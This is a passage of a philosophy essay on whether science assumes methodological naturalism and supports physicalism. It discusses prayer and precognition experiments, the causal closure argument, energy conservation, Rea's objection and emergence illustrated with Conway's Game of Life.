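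Pennock's more substantial argument is that controlled experiments require lawful regularity. If supernatural beings could suspend the laws of nature, an experimenter could never be sure what had produced a result. But if trials showed that prayer heals the sick, though only when the Catholic Church has approved the prayer and a priest has baptized the patient, science would be revolutionized and most chemists' experiments would still work as before. And if some god interfered with every experiment, a rule excluding the supernatural from science would not make the results reliable. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that no god, angel or devil would interfere with his experiments, but, in line with the provisory reading, he justified the assumption by the success he had had with it.

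Miller told the Dover court that supernatural explanations are "science stoppers." A dentist who credits prayer for a patient's recovery, for example, has no reason to keep looking for what happened to the nerve. Boudry and colleagues agree that she should keep looking, but their reason is that such searches have usually succeeded. They think giving up is sometimes right, as when psychologists stopped looking for hidden meanings in dreams.

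Another argument is that supernatural claims are untestable. Eugenie Scott, who directed an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, argued that any observation is compatible with the actions of an omnipotent creator. Some supernatural claims are untestable. In the nineteenth century Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the earth with the fossils already in it, which no observation could refute. But other supernatural claims are more specific. Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that he would believe in design if he saw an angel and others confirmed that he was not mad. He added that he might be convinced if human beings were made of brass or iron and had no connection with any other organism.

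The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that anyone can make the hypothesis of a designer fit the facts by choosing the designer's aims afterwards. For example, the hypothesis of a god whose highest priority is to make bacteria with tails perfectly predicts that there will be bacteria with tails. Sober would therefore allow assumptions about a designer's aims only if they have independent support. Boudry and colleagues think this is too strict, because it excludes all the interesting hypotheses. Sober's objection is strong against people who choose the aims to fit what they already know, but weaker when believers say in advance what they expect, such as that prayer will help the sick.

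### Forrest's argument from success

Barbara Forrest, a philosopher who also testified at the Dover trial, had asked five years earlier whether scientists who follow the rule must conclude that nothing supernatural exists. Forrest's *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) answers that they need not, since the conclusion does not follow logically. To prove it, someone would have to know everything there is. But Forrest thinks it is the only reasonable conclusion, for four reasons taken together:

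- People who follow the rule have been very successful.
- They have gained a massive amount of knowledge.
- Nobody has a comparable method for learning about the supernatural.
- There is consequently no conclusive evidence that anything supernatural exists.

Forrest also considers the view that the rule is compatible with any belief about what exists. People do combine it with belief in God, but Forrest argues that they then need a second method for learning about God, and nobody has shown that any such method works. Intuition and revelation might be sources of knowledge, but there is no procedure for telling a genuine revelation from a mistaken one.

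Forrest concludes that people may deny the supernatural tentatively, as they deny that there are fairies. The supernatural is logically possible, but so is a winged horse, and horses lack the genes for wings. A chicken with teeth is a more serious possibility because chickens carry an unexpressed gene for teeth. Forrest thinks nobody can name a comparable condition that would make a supernatural being a serious possibility.

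Part of this argument conflicts with the rest. Forrest also holds that scientists could never confirm anything supernatural, because a successful test would only show that the thing had been natural all along. Boudry and colleagues object that she then cannot count the failure to find it as evidence. A little probability theory shows why. Let S be the claim that something supernatural exists, and N the fact that scientists have found no evidence of it. Then:

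odds of S given N = odds of S before × P(N | S) / P(N | not S)

The failure to find evidence of the supernatural counts against its existence only if scientists might have found such evidence had it existed. If they could not have, the failure was certain whether or not the supernatural exists, so it does not change the odds. Forrest's argument therefore needs the provisory reading, on which science excludes the supernatural because of the evidence so far and not by rule. Even then, it works only against supernatural beings whose actions would probably have left evidence. It does not count against a god who never intervenes, though her demand for a method of knowing about such a god still applies.

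### Plantinga's objection

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and a Christian, argues that believers trying to understand something should use everything they know, including what they know by faith. One of his examples is the economist Herbert Simon's 1990 theory of altruism. Simon argued that people sacrifice their own interests for others partly because they readily learn from those around them and cannot always tell which lessons reduce their chances of leaving descendants. Plantinga replies that Christians already have a different account of someone like Mother Teresa, in which her behavior is not irrational. If that account is true, a Christian who sets it aside to study altruism is ignoring relevant evidence.

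Plantinga accepts that people of different faiths can do much of science together by leaving out whatever some of them reject. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, a Catholic, wanted physics to work this way. But Plantinga points out that materialist assumptions would have to be left out too, and he thinks Christians may also pursue a science of their own that starts from Christian belief.

He also denies that definitions can settle the issue. Even if the claim that God directly created life would stop further research, "it does not follow that God did not directly create life." He adds that God may not have arranged the world for the convenience of scientists. Boudry and colleagues, who are not theists, accept both points and use them against the intrinsic reading.

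Forrest would ask how believers know that their revelation is genuine. Plantinga can reply that people often know things they cannot prove to others, as someone with a toothache knows that his tooth hurts. But reports of pain broadly agree, whereas reports of revelation from different religions conflict, which is a reason for caution about any one of them. Believers who use everything they know must also use the history of science, including the many events that people once attributed to God and can now explain by natural causes. Plantinga's objection is therefore stronger against a rule that excludes evidence by definition than against one that rests on evidence.

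Others defend the rule because they want it to be neutral about religion. Ruse's *Methodological Naturalism Under Attack* (2005) treats the rule as a working hypothesis that people can understand nature in terms of unguided laws, which they can adopt without being atheists. This neutrality reassures religious people that they can accept evolution. Boudry calls the neutrality of science about God "a politically convenient fiction" and thinks it has backfired, because it gives the impression that scientists excluded God unfairly.

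Whether Boudry is right depends on what God is said to do. Scientists can test the claim that God heals the sick when strangers ask him to, but they have no obvious way to test the claim that he sustains the laws of nature and never departs from them, so they can be neutral about that one.

### A trial of prayer

Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, tested a claim of this kind on 1,802 patients awaiting heart-bypass surgery at six American hospitals. They randomly assigned the patients to three groups. They told two groups that others might or might not pray for them, and arranged prayers for only one of the two. They told the third group that others would pray for them, and arranged prayers for that group too.

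Members of two Catholic communities and one Protestant group prayed for each patient for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. They knew only the patient's first name and last initial, and they prayed for a successful operation and a quick recovery without complications. The nurses who reviewed the medical records did not know which group a patient was in. The researchers hoped prayer would reduce the proportion of patients with complications by about ten percentage points.

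| What the patients knew | Whether the groups prayed for them | Patients | With a complication within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might receive prayers | Yes | 604 | 52% |
| They might receive prayers | No | 597 | 51% |
| They would receive prayers | Yes | 601 | 59% |

The prayers made no detectable difference to patients who did not know whether they were receiving them. Patients who knew they were being prayed for did somewhat worse. The researchers had no clear explanation for this and said it might be due to chance.

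According to the Harvard Gazette (2006), some skeptics had objected that studying prayer is a waste of money because prayer lies beyond science. This is the intrinsic reading, and two members of the research team, a scientist and a clergyman, rejected it. They thought there were enough stories of recovery after prayer to justify a proper study. If 40 percent of patients in the first group and 50 percent in the second had developed complications, the skeptics would have struggled to explain why scientists could learn nothing from the difference.

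The negative result is weaker evidence than it may seem. About 95 percent or more of the patients in every group expected friends, relatives or members of their congregations to pray for them, so the trial tested only the effect of additional prayers from strangers. Those strangers also had to use a set phrase and received no news of the patients, unlike in their normal prayers. Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues had already written in *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* (2002) that the trial was not designed to find out whether God exists or responds to prayer. A believer can say that God does not choose whom to heal according to a randomized list. That answer is compatible with belief in God, but it gives up the claim that such prayers reduce complications on average.

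### Experiments on seeing the future

Experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to perceive future events, are far easier to repeat. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that he took as evidence for it. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side at random only after they had guessed, so by chance they should have been right half the time. They were right in 53.1 percent of the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures and did no better than chance with other pictures.

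Other psychologists could not reproduce some of these findings. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated another of the nine experiments three times, with a total of 150 participants, and found no effect. But Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and concluded that the effect was real. Critics replied that journals prefer positive results, and that researchers who try several ways of analyzing their data will often find one that seems to show an effect.

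Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, designed a replication of Bem's first experiment to rule out such explanations. The team agreed on the procedure with a panel of 15 researchers who believed that Bem had found extrasensory perception and 14 who did not. It published its plan before collecting any data, and the participants' answers went straight into a public archive. Outside auditors checked the work. The team would announce a conclusion only if four separate statistical tests agreed.

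All four tests indicated no effect. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people in 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, and the participants guessed correctly 49.89 percent of the time. In a sample of this size, chance alone would typically produce a result about a quarter of a percentage point away from 50 percent. A true rate of 53.1 percent would have been easy to detect. The tests could not rule out a very small effect, since they would often miss a true rate of 50.2 percent.

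Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, repeated the experiment three more times with 26,483 online participants. They also ran trials in which a random number generator made the guesses, to check that the equipment did not favor one result.

| Experiment | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
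|---|---|---|
| Bem, 2011 | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first study | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second study | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, third study | 217,800 | 50.07% |

None of the four replications found Bem's effect. In the first of the later studies, people guessed slightly worse than chance. The researchers predicted this would happen again, and in the second study it did. A deviation that large would occur by chance only about once in 77 such studies. The deviation disappeared in the third and largest study. The researchers think a statistical accident or a flaw in the method is more plausible than the explanation a believer could suggest, that people were using precognition to avoid the pictures.

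These experiments are what we would expect on the provisory reading. The researchers agreed beforehand on what would count as finding precognition, rather than excluding it by definition, and they did not find it.

### Quine on telepathy

Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) compares science to a game decided by predictions, as baseball is decided by runs. Scientists must predict what people will observe, but the game is "not committed to the physical, whatever that means." Quine could therefore count even telepathy as a scientific option.

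If Kekecs and colleagues had found a success rate of 53 percent and other laboratories had confirmed it, their method would have needed no change, because their published plan already specified the results that would support precognition. Physicalists, however, would have had to explain how a picture that the computer had not yet chosen could influence a guess. Physicalism could have survived if physicists had discovered an unknown signal. But the effect Bem reported depended on whether people would find the picture exciting. If physicists had found no signal, the best explanation might have been a basic law about minds, and physicalism as Wilson defines it would be false.

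Telepathy would also refute empiricism, which Quine regarded as science's discovery that information about the world reaches people only through their senses. Yet he thought that "science after such a convulsion would still be science," because scientists would go on testing their theories by predicting what people would sense. He even allowed that they might decide to test theories by predicting telepathic and divine messages as well.

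Walleczek and colleagues disagree, and write that confirmed psychic powers would force scientists to revise the scientific method as they now understand it. Experimenters assume that nobody's mind can affect a measurement except in ordinary ways. Some parapsychologists explain failed replications by "experimenter psi," the idea that a researcher's own psychic powers spoil the result. If this could happen, researchers would need new precautions, which Quine could accept without giving up the test of prediction. But if believers could explain every failure this way, no result would count against their claim, and it would have the same defect as Gosse's claim about fossils.

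Quine also wrote that "science itself teaches that there is no clairvoyance." Keil (2003), in *Science Itself Teaches*, objects that nobody has discovered this by experiment. People have inferred it from the lack of good evidence for clairvoyance, which is a more indirect kind of discovery. Keil adds that experiments alone cannot settle what counts as evidence. Defenders of the provisory reading can accept the first point, because they claim only that the evidence so far supports the rule.

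Second, Forrest and Plantinga disagree about whether revelation is evidence. Quine would let people take their ideas from revelation and then judge those ideas by their predictions. This is fair to someone who believes on religious grounds that prayer heals, and it is how the researchers treated that belief in the heart-bypass trial. It does not help with revelations that predict nothing observable, such as the doctrine that God forgives sins.

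## Whether scientific method supports physicalism

Naturalists who have found no good evidence of gods or telepathy still have to decide whether a pain, such as Paul's toothache, is physical. It might be a nonphysical part of nature with its own laws, as Chalmers thinks. Most physicalists believe that the sciences provide strong evidence against this view, and their main argument starts from the movement of Paul's hand as he phones the dentist.

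### The causal argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or physical causes fully fix its chance.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. These effects do not systematically have two separate causes.

It follows that mental events are not separate from physical ones. Paul's hand moves because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because nerve cells fire. If the physical world is causally closed (premise 1), every step back through his brain has a sufficient physical cause. But Paul's pain also caused the movement, because it made him phone. Unless the movement had two complete causes, the pain must be part of that physical chain.

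Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out a version in which a mental event can be a cause only by being identical with the physical cause. Stoljar draws a weaker conclusion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his version, if one event causes an effect, no other event also causes it unless it supervenes on the first. Paul's pain must then supervene on state B but need not be identical with it. Stoljar takes this to establish physicalism, but a necessitation dualist, who regards pain as nonphysical, could also accept that conclusion about pain.

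Everyday experience is enough to suggest that pain makes people act and that actions don't regularly have two complete causes. But closure needs scientific evidence, so a naturalist's reason to be a physicalist depends largely on how good that evidence is.

### How scientists came to accept closure

Some critics say physicalism rests on an unargued commitment and point out that it became popular only in recent decades. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Papineau replies that philosophers' views have followed scientists' changing views about what can move a physical thing.

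In the early seventeenth century, the leading physicists held that a body keeps a constant velocity unless another body strikes it. Leibniz saw that this left no way for Descartes's non-material mind to move matter. He proposed that mind and body stay in step through a harmony arranged in advance, with neither acting on the other, rather than concluding that the mind is physical.

Newton's physics allowed forces that act without contact, and didn't limit the number of kinds. Early Newtonians believed in mental and vital forces alongside magnetic, chemical and gravitational ones. Newton's principles did not require mental forces to follow laws, so a decision could start a movement spontaneously. For about a century and a half, physicists gave people no reason to doubt that a nonphysical mind moves the body.

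The conservation of energy changed this in the mid-nineteenth century, though less than one might expect. Hermann von Helmholtz, whose 1847 pamphlet did much to establish the principle, opposed the idea of a life force. According to legend, he had signed an oath in blood as a student, declaring that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in living things. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* quotes Driesch's account of Helmholtz's reasoning. If a life force could briefly suspend a body's weight, the body could rise without using energy and then do work once its weight returned. Repeating this would produce a perpetual motion machine.

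Helmholtz's argument works against a life force that can switch gravity off without using energy, but not against one that conserves energy as gravity does. Lifting a stone stores energy, which is released when the stone falls. The lawful mental forces that the phrase "nervous energy" refers to could store and release energy in the same way.

Scientists who believed in these forces had to give up the idea of spontaneous acts of will, which commentators at the time saw as a problem for free will. They were naturalists but not physicalists. Their view was consistent with scientific method, because nobody yet had good evidence that nerve cells work by ordinary forces alone. Trust in scientific method leads to physicalism only if the findings support it.

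In Papineau's view they did so in the twentieth century, with the detailed study of nerve cells. By the middle of the century only a minority still believed in special mental or vital forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism in the 1950s. Some, such as Herbert Feigl, appealed to closure openly. Papineau thinks others relied on it without mentioning it. Lewis and Armstrong, for example, argued that pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, and that a physical state is known to play it. Nobody could know that a physical state plays this role if a nonphysical force might be moving Paul's arm.

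### Pain that does nothing

A dualist can accept closure and deny that pain has physical effects. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, state B causes both Paul's pain and his phone call, and the pain does not cause the call.

The usual objection is that if pain never makes anyone say "it hurts," these words seem to give the dentist no reason to think Paul is in pain. Stoljar thinks the matter is far from settled, because one thing can be evidence for another that did not cause it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low pressure causes both, and B could likewise cause both the pain and the words. This reply is harder to apply to Paul's own belief that he is in pain. If that belief is a state of his brain, the pain did not cause it either, and he would have held it even if nothing hurt.

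Tiehen thinks it is almost indisputable that mental events affect what people do. In *Explaining Causal Closure*, he compares epiphenomenalists to people who believe in unicorns and, when nobody finds any hoofprints, add that unicorns leave none. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because we have all experienced pain but not unicorns. But it is fair to a dualist who expected the mind to move the body and adopted epiphenomenalism only after physiologists found no sign that it does.

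### Two causes for one movement

The dualist might instead say that Paul's hand movement had two complete causes, B and the pain. Effects sometimes do have two causes, as in Gertler's example of two alarm clocks that go off together, each loud enough to wake the sleeper. The second alarm does not make the first any less able to wake the sleeper. Likewise, the pain could still cause the movement even though B was also enough to cause it.

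Stoljar accepts that such cases occur but finds it hard to believe that they are widespread. Tiehen explains why nobody could have a good reason to think the hand movement had two causes, even if it did. When two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment, they leave two wounds, so there is separate evidence for each. B and a nonphysical pain would leave only one set of traces, all of which B already explains.

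Nonreductive physicalists face a version of this problem, because they also deny that pain is identical with B. They reply that having two causes is objectionable only if the causes are independent. If Paul's brain being in state B is all it takes for him to be in pain, then his pain is not an additional cause in the way a second bullet is. This reply works only for physicalists who can explain why B is enough for pain, which the necessitation dualist cannot do.

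Some physicalists avoid having two causes by denying that B is the cause. Papineau describes a pigeon that pecks at tiles of any shade of red. When it pecks at a crimson tile, the cause seems to be that the tile is red, not that it is crimson, since a scarlet tile would have had the same effect. Similarly, Paul would have phoned whichever exact pattern of nerve activity had realized his pain. On this view, the pain is the cause and B is not, so closure in the strict sense is false. But the pain still consists of nothing beyond physical activity, so not every physicalist has to defend strict closure.

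Dualists have tried a similar idea. According to the web article *Delegatory Dualism*, Bradford Saad proposed in 2025 that brain states pass their causal role to the experiences they produce. When someone winces, the pain causes the wince in place of the brain state, so the wince does not have two causes. But because the pain has the same effects the brain state would have had, the muscles move exactly as a physicalist would predict. Evidence that pains are nonphysical would therefore have to come from arguments like those about Mary and zombies rather than from physiology.

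### Energy and chance

Many philosophers think closure follows from the laws of physics, particularly the conservation of energy. Tiehen quotes Dennett, who asks where a nonphysical mind would get the energy to change the path of anything in the brain. Lewis thought that if nonphysical things affected the motion of particles, physics as we know it would be "Not just silent, not just incomplete—wrong."

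Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, begin by stating the objection more carefully. Physicists hold that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that crosses its boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this with the number of people in a room, which, leaving aside births and deaths, changes only when someone goes through a door. The objection can't rest on the total energy of the universe, because cosmologists doubt that anyone can define it, or on the energy in a brain being constant, because the brain exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. So the objection has to be that a nonphysical mind would make energy appear or disappear inside the brain, and that this never happens.

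Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that conservation depends on symmetry. If the laws for a system are the same at all times, the system conserves energy, and the converse also holds. Cucu and Pitts apply this to a proposal by the dualist E. J. Lowe, who thought that a mind could alter physical constants in the brain without disturbing the conservation laws. They take a simple field, with the value φ at each point, and let a constant k in its equations vary. The energy at a point then obeys:

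rate of change of energy + net outflow of energy = ½ φ² × rate of change of k

The right side is zero only when k is constant, so energy does not balance if a mind changes k, and Lowe's proposal fails. Other attempts to keep the balance also fail. The philosopher W. D. Hart suggested that the mind has its own energy, which it exchanges with the body, but Cucu and Pitts point out that no one can say how much of a belief would offset the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two meters per second.

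They advise dualists to accept that the brain does not always conserve energy. Suppose that Susie's soul acts on her nerves when she decides to raise her arm. It acts during her life but not before it, so the laws for her brain are not the same at all times. Noether's theorem then gives no reason to expect her brain to conserve energy. Insisting that it must assumes that no soul acts on it, which is what the objection was supposed to prove. Physicists and engineers often work with systems that do not conserve energy because something outside acts on them.

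Cucu and Pitts are right that the theorem does not exclude a soul. Their comparison with engineering helps the dualist less, because an engineer can recover the balance by widening the system to include its surroundings, and the dualist cannot. They also admit that, without independent arguments for a nonphysical mind, expecting an exception in the brain would be unreasonable, like thinking that conservation holds everywhere except on Venus. So the principle's success elsewhere supports closure, but only as much as any well-tested regularity supports a conclusion about a case nobody has checked.

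Quantum mechanics changes what closure claims without weakening it. On the usual interpretation, physical causes do not settle which of several outcomes occurs, which may seem to let the mind influence the outcome, but Papineau argues that they do settle the chances. Suppose the physical conditions give a nerve cell in Paul's brain a 50 percent chance of firing. If his pain raises this to 60 percent, the physical conditions had not fixed the chance, and closure is false. If the chance stays at 50 percent, the pain has made no difference. Quantum mechanics may help dualists in another way, because Friedrich Beck and John Eccles argued in 1992 that the uncertainty in quantum quantities would let a mind influence the brain without using energy. Their theory would still violate closure if the influence changed the chances.

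### Whether physicists describe causes at all

In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen argues that no set of physical truths implies closure. His argument depends on a kind of causation in which one thing prevents another from interfering. For example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that was about to shoot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The fighter pilot is one cause of the destruction, although she never fired at the target or passed any energy to it.

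Now suppose a nonphysical force is about to stop Paul's hand on its way to the phone, and his nonphysical pain blocks it. The hand moves exactly as physicists would predict, and no energy appears or disappears. Yet the pain makes a difference, because without it the hand would stop. The physical facts and laws of our world could all hold in this case even though closure is false.

Some philosophers would deny that the pain caused anything, because on their theory a cause must pass on something like energy. Tiehen answers that this theory is a problem for physicalists too, since many causes in the special sciences seem to work by removing an obstacle. The dualist Sophie Gibb has developed an account of the mind on which mental causes work this way, and she argues in *The causal closure principle* (2015) that all current formulations of closure share a serious flaw. Nobody has any reason to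 believe that a force was about to stop Paul's hand, so the example is not evidence against closure, but it does show that closure needs support beyond the laws of physics.

Physicists may not describe causes at all. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that the idea of a cause is a relic philosophers should drop. His successors point out that the basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, whereas causes normally come before their effects. These equations also relate the whole state of a large region to a later event, and do not single out the striking of a match as what lit it. *Causal Stance* (2026) concludes that "physical causal closure" has no definition in physics. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) holds that physicists need only the claim that physical states alone determine how physical states change.

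Stoljar thinks little follows from this, because sciences that never use the word "cause" still imply that some things cause others. The argument can also be made without the word. If physical states alone determine what Paul's hand does, and his pain is something separate from them, then his hand would have moved in the same way without the pain. A dualist has to deny one of these claims or accept the conclusion. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* does not help the dualist either, because all mental states in its framework supervene on physical ones.

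Russell's point is a bigger problem for the evidence for closure. Melnyk argues that because scientists have found physical causes for very many physical effects, we can infer that all physical effects have them. Tiehen replies that if there are no causes in basic physics, none of these examples can come from there. A physicalist also has to show that causation itself is physical, and cannot do so with an argument that presupposes closure. The obvious alternative is to argue that a world without extra, nonphysical relations is simpler. But Tiehen asks why the physicalist shouldn't then use simplicity to argue for physicalism about pain as well, and leave out the causal argument.

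### What would explain closure

Tiehen is a physicalist, but in *Explaining Causal Closure* he argues that reductive physicalists, who think that every event is physical, should not use the causal argument. His reason is that, on their view, closure is true simply because there are no nonphysical events to cause anything.

Many true claims resemble closure in this respect. The Kansas City Royals did not win baseball's 2003 World Series, so every event that has a cause has a cause other than a Royals team that won it. The team that did win caused things, and its effects did not all have two separate causes. It follows that the winners were not the Royals. Every step is correct, but nobody would argue this way, because the only reason to believe that a championship Royals team caused nothing is that there was no such team. If the Royals had won, their victory would have caused celebrations,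 as any team's would.

Tiehen thinks that reductive physicalists should take the same view of nonphysical pain: they can deny that it exists, but not claim that it would be powerless if it did. Papineau writes that if conscious properties were nonphysical, they would be epiphenomenal, but this assumes that something besides the absence of nonphysical events keeps the physical world closed. If closure were also an independent law of nature, it would have two complete explanations. Physicalists object to the dualist's account of Paul's hand because it adds an explanation with no evidence of its own, and the same objection would apply here.

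He proposes a different argument from the same evidence. If nonphysical minds acted on the body, we would expect to find physical effects that physical causes could not explain. So far nobody has found a clear case, and the best explanation for this is that every event is physical. On this argument, closure is a consequence of physicalism and not a reason for it. If Chalmers or Jackson showed that pain is nonphysical, we would lose our reason to believe in closure and could conclude that pain moves the body.

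Tiehen is right that physicalists often treat closure as independently known, but he seems to concede too much to the dualist. If physiologists have explained the firing of certain cells in detail, a successful argument about zombies does not make those explanations worse. A dualist would have to say that nonphysical pain has its effects elsewhere, in cells or circumstances nobody has examined closely. How plausible that is depends on how much of the path from pain to action physiologists have explained.

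Gertler objects to closure for another reason. Physicists describe the structure and behavior of things. It is almost trivial that they can explain whatever they describe in these terms, but no experiment could show that the terms capture everything about a physical event. If the movement of Paul's hand has some further aspect, his pain might be needed to explain it. This is a good objection to the claim that scientists have shown closure to hold for every aspect of physical events. But when people say that pain made Paul reach for the phone, they mean that it made his hand move, and movement is the part that physicists describe. If his pain explains only a further aspect of the movement, it still does not explain why his hand moved, as common sense expects it to.

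### Following the sciences to physicalism

Stoljar presents a second argument that doesn't mention causes, and he finds it rather more persuasive. It is rational to let the methods of natural science guide one's view of what exists. These methods in fact lead to physicalism. So it is rational to believe physicalism.

Few philosophers openly reject the first of these claims. A critic might cite vitalism against the second, but Stoljar answers that he is describing the most likely view now, not denying that others were possible. It also doesn't matter that biologists cannot reduce their theories to physics, since physicalism does not require this. Stoljar also makes Lycan's point that Mary's case, if it works, does not help a dualist who wants to remain a naturalist.

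The argument is weakest where Stoljar describes what the sciences lead to. Chalmers accepts everything in a neuroscience textbook, and as Gertler points out, no observation could show that B cannot occur without pain. The choice between identifying pain with B and connecting them by a law of nature therefore depends on the preference for simpler theories. That preference gives a naturalist a modest reason to be a physicalist, but a convincing argument about zombies could outweigh it.

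Stoljar warns that most philosophers live in a physicalist intellectual culture and are therefore likely to accept weak arguments for physicalism. This warning applies to both of the arguments he gives.

### Rea: naturalists cannot be materialists

Michael Rea holds that naturalists are not entitled to accept physicalism. In *How Successful Is Naturalism?*, he describes naturalism as a research program rather than a thesis. A research program, for Rea, is a set of dispositions to trust some sources of evidence and not others. Naturalists treat only the methods of science as basic, meaning that they trust those methods without first checking them against anything else. Rea argues that naturalism cannot be a thesis because naturalists want to follow science wherever it leads, and it might lead them to reject any thesis they had adopted. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews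 of *World Without Design*, the book in which he developed this view, Rea also supports it by applying Hempel's dilemma to naturalism instead of physicalism.

Rea then argues that this program leads to dualism. The argument concerns what a thing could and could not survive. Paul's tooth can survive a filling, but it cannot survive being ground to powder. The dentist can observe that the tooth is cracked, but she cannot observe what must or could not happen to it. Rea concludes that scientific method gives her no good reason to think that the tooth has these limits in itself. The best explanation a naturalist can give of how people know about these limits is that human ways of thinking create them. But human thinking cannot create the limits of minds, presumably because a mind would already have to exist to decide what it takes for it to exist. Rea infers that minds are not material objects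 and that naturalists should believe in something like souls.

Naturalists also tend to believe only in things that scientists can investigate, which souls supposedly are not. Rea calls this conflict "dissonance" and concludes that naturalism fails by its own standards, although nobody can refute a research program. In *Naturalism and Ontology*, he answers a hostile reviewer and restates his main point that naturalists must give up both materialism and the belief that material objects exist independently of minds.

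Melnyk, reviewing *World Without Design*, questions each stage of Rea's argument. Rea starts from the idea that naturalists are people with a high regard for scientific method. Melnyk replies that this regard is already a disposition, so it is no surprise that Rea does not arrive at a thesis. Melnyk also rejects Rea's claim that evidence can never favor one research program over another. A naturalist and someone who trusts religious experience still share many methods, including a dislike of contradictions. If reports of religious experience kept contradicting one another, the believer would have a reason independent of naturalism to stop relying on them.

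Melnyk's boldest reply is that naturalists could do without lasting material objects. They can say that there is something tooth-like in Paul's mouth now, and again a moment later. Whether this series counts as one surviving tooth is then a matter of human habit or convention. Everything would look and feel the same, so the naturalist has not made an obvious mistake. If minds are also series of events, Rea's argument no longer leads to souls, because there is no lasting mind whose limits need explaining.

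This reply works against Rea's conclusion, though some people will be reluctant to accept what it commits them to. Rea's argument also threatens physicalism less than Chalmers's does, because it has nothing to do with pain or the brain and would lead to souls whatever physiologists discovered. Naturalists who accept inference to the best explanation may still want a hypothesis about what exists to do more than provide the best explanation, because scientists usually want positing a new entity to lead to predictions.

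### What would count against closure

Physiologists could in principle find evidence against closure. They would have to record a nerve cell on the path to a voluntary movement, along with everything known to affect it, such as signals from other cells and the chemicals around it. Closure would be in serious trouble if the cell regularly fired when these conditions should have kept it silent, and did so when the person had decided to move. If physical conditions fix only the chance that the cell fires, the evidence would be a cell that fired more often than those conditions allow. Cucu and Pitts think measuring energy would be a poor way to look for this, because conservation of energy in a brain can be tested only very indirectly, and they recommend looking at the causes instead.

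Cucu writes in *Turning the Tables* that no research on voluntary action has specifically addressed this question. He argues that a closer look at the physiology supports the view that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Cucu and Pitts report his opinion that there is probably a conspicuous gap in the chain of physical causes. But a gap in physiologists' knowledge doesn't show that a physical cause is missing, and they have filled many such gaps before. Still, if Cucu is right about the research, the evidence for closure is less direct than Papineau's history suggests. It comes mostly from studies of how nerve cells work in general, and physicalists have extended it to the cases where a nonphysical mind would be most likely to act.

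The experiment would also be hard to interpret. Researchers could not compare the same cell with and without the person's decision to move while keeping everything physical the same, because a decision goes with a difference in the brain, as dualists like Chalmers agree. They would have to compare the cell's behavior with a calculation of what known forces would make it do, and small errors in the calculation could hide a small mental influence or look like one.

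Even a clear and repeatable deviation would not settle what caused it. If similar deviations turned up in nonliving matter, physicists would probably add a new physical force. If they occurred only with decisions and obeyed a basic law about minds, naturalists would have to give up physicalism, and their position would be something like that of the nineteenth-century scientists who looked for laws of mental force. If researchers traced the whole path from Paul's tooth to his hand and found no deviation, they would have confirmed closure but not shown that his pain is physical, because Chalmers's 1996 theory and Saad's theory also predict no deviation.

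## Emergence: when higher-level features break with physicalism

If nerve cells departed from the known laws of physics when people made decisions, the brain as a whole would do something that nobody could work out from its atoms and the laws they obey elsewhere. Philosophers call this strong emergence, and a naturalist who believes in it cannot be a physicalist.

Emergent features depend on a thing's parts but are partly independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on the dust and debris in it but not on any particular speck. People can also understand tornadoes well without knowing particle physics. Physicalists can accept this much independence, which philosophers call weak emergence.

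### A glider and a rule for gliders

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, takes place on a grid of squares. Each square, or cell, is either live or dead and has eight neighbors. At every step, three rules apply to all the cells at once:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive.
- Every other cell dies or stays dead.

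In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so it seems to crawl across the grid. No cell moves, and the rules don't mention movement or gliders. But anyone who recognizes a glider can predict, without calculating what any cell does in between, that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way.

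The glider is weakly emergent. Its movement is a new kind of fact with regularities of its own, but the starting cells and the three rules completely determine it. Mark Bedau, a philosopher who studies complex systems, defines weak emergence more narrowly, requiring that the only way to find out what a system will do is to work through every step. Many starting patterns in the Game of Life meet this requirement, but a lone glider does not, because a simple formula gives its position.

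Suppose the game had a fourth rule, under which the cell ten squares ahead of a glider comes alive whenever five live cells form one. Players who had studied only other patterns would never guess this. The grid would still contain nothing but cells, and the new rule would be as regular as the others. But gliders would be strongly emergent, because the rule would apply only to them and would make a cell do something that the first three rules forbid.

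### Broad's laws linking levels

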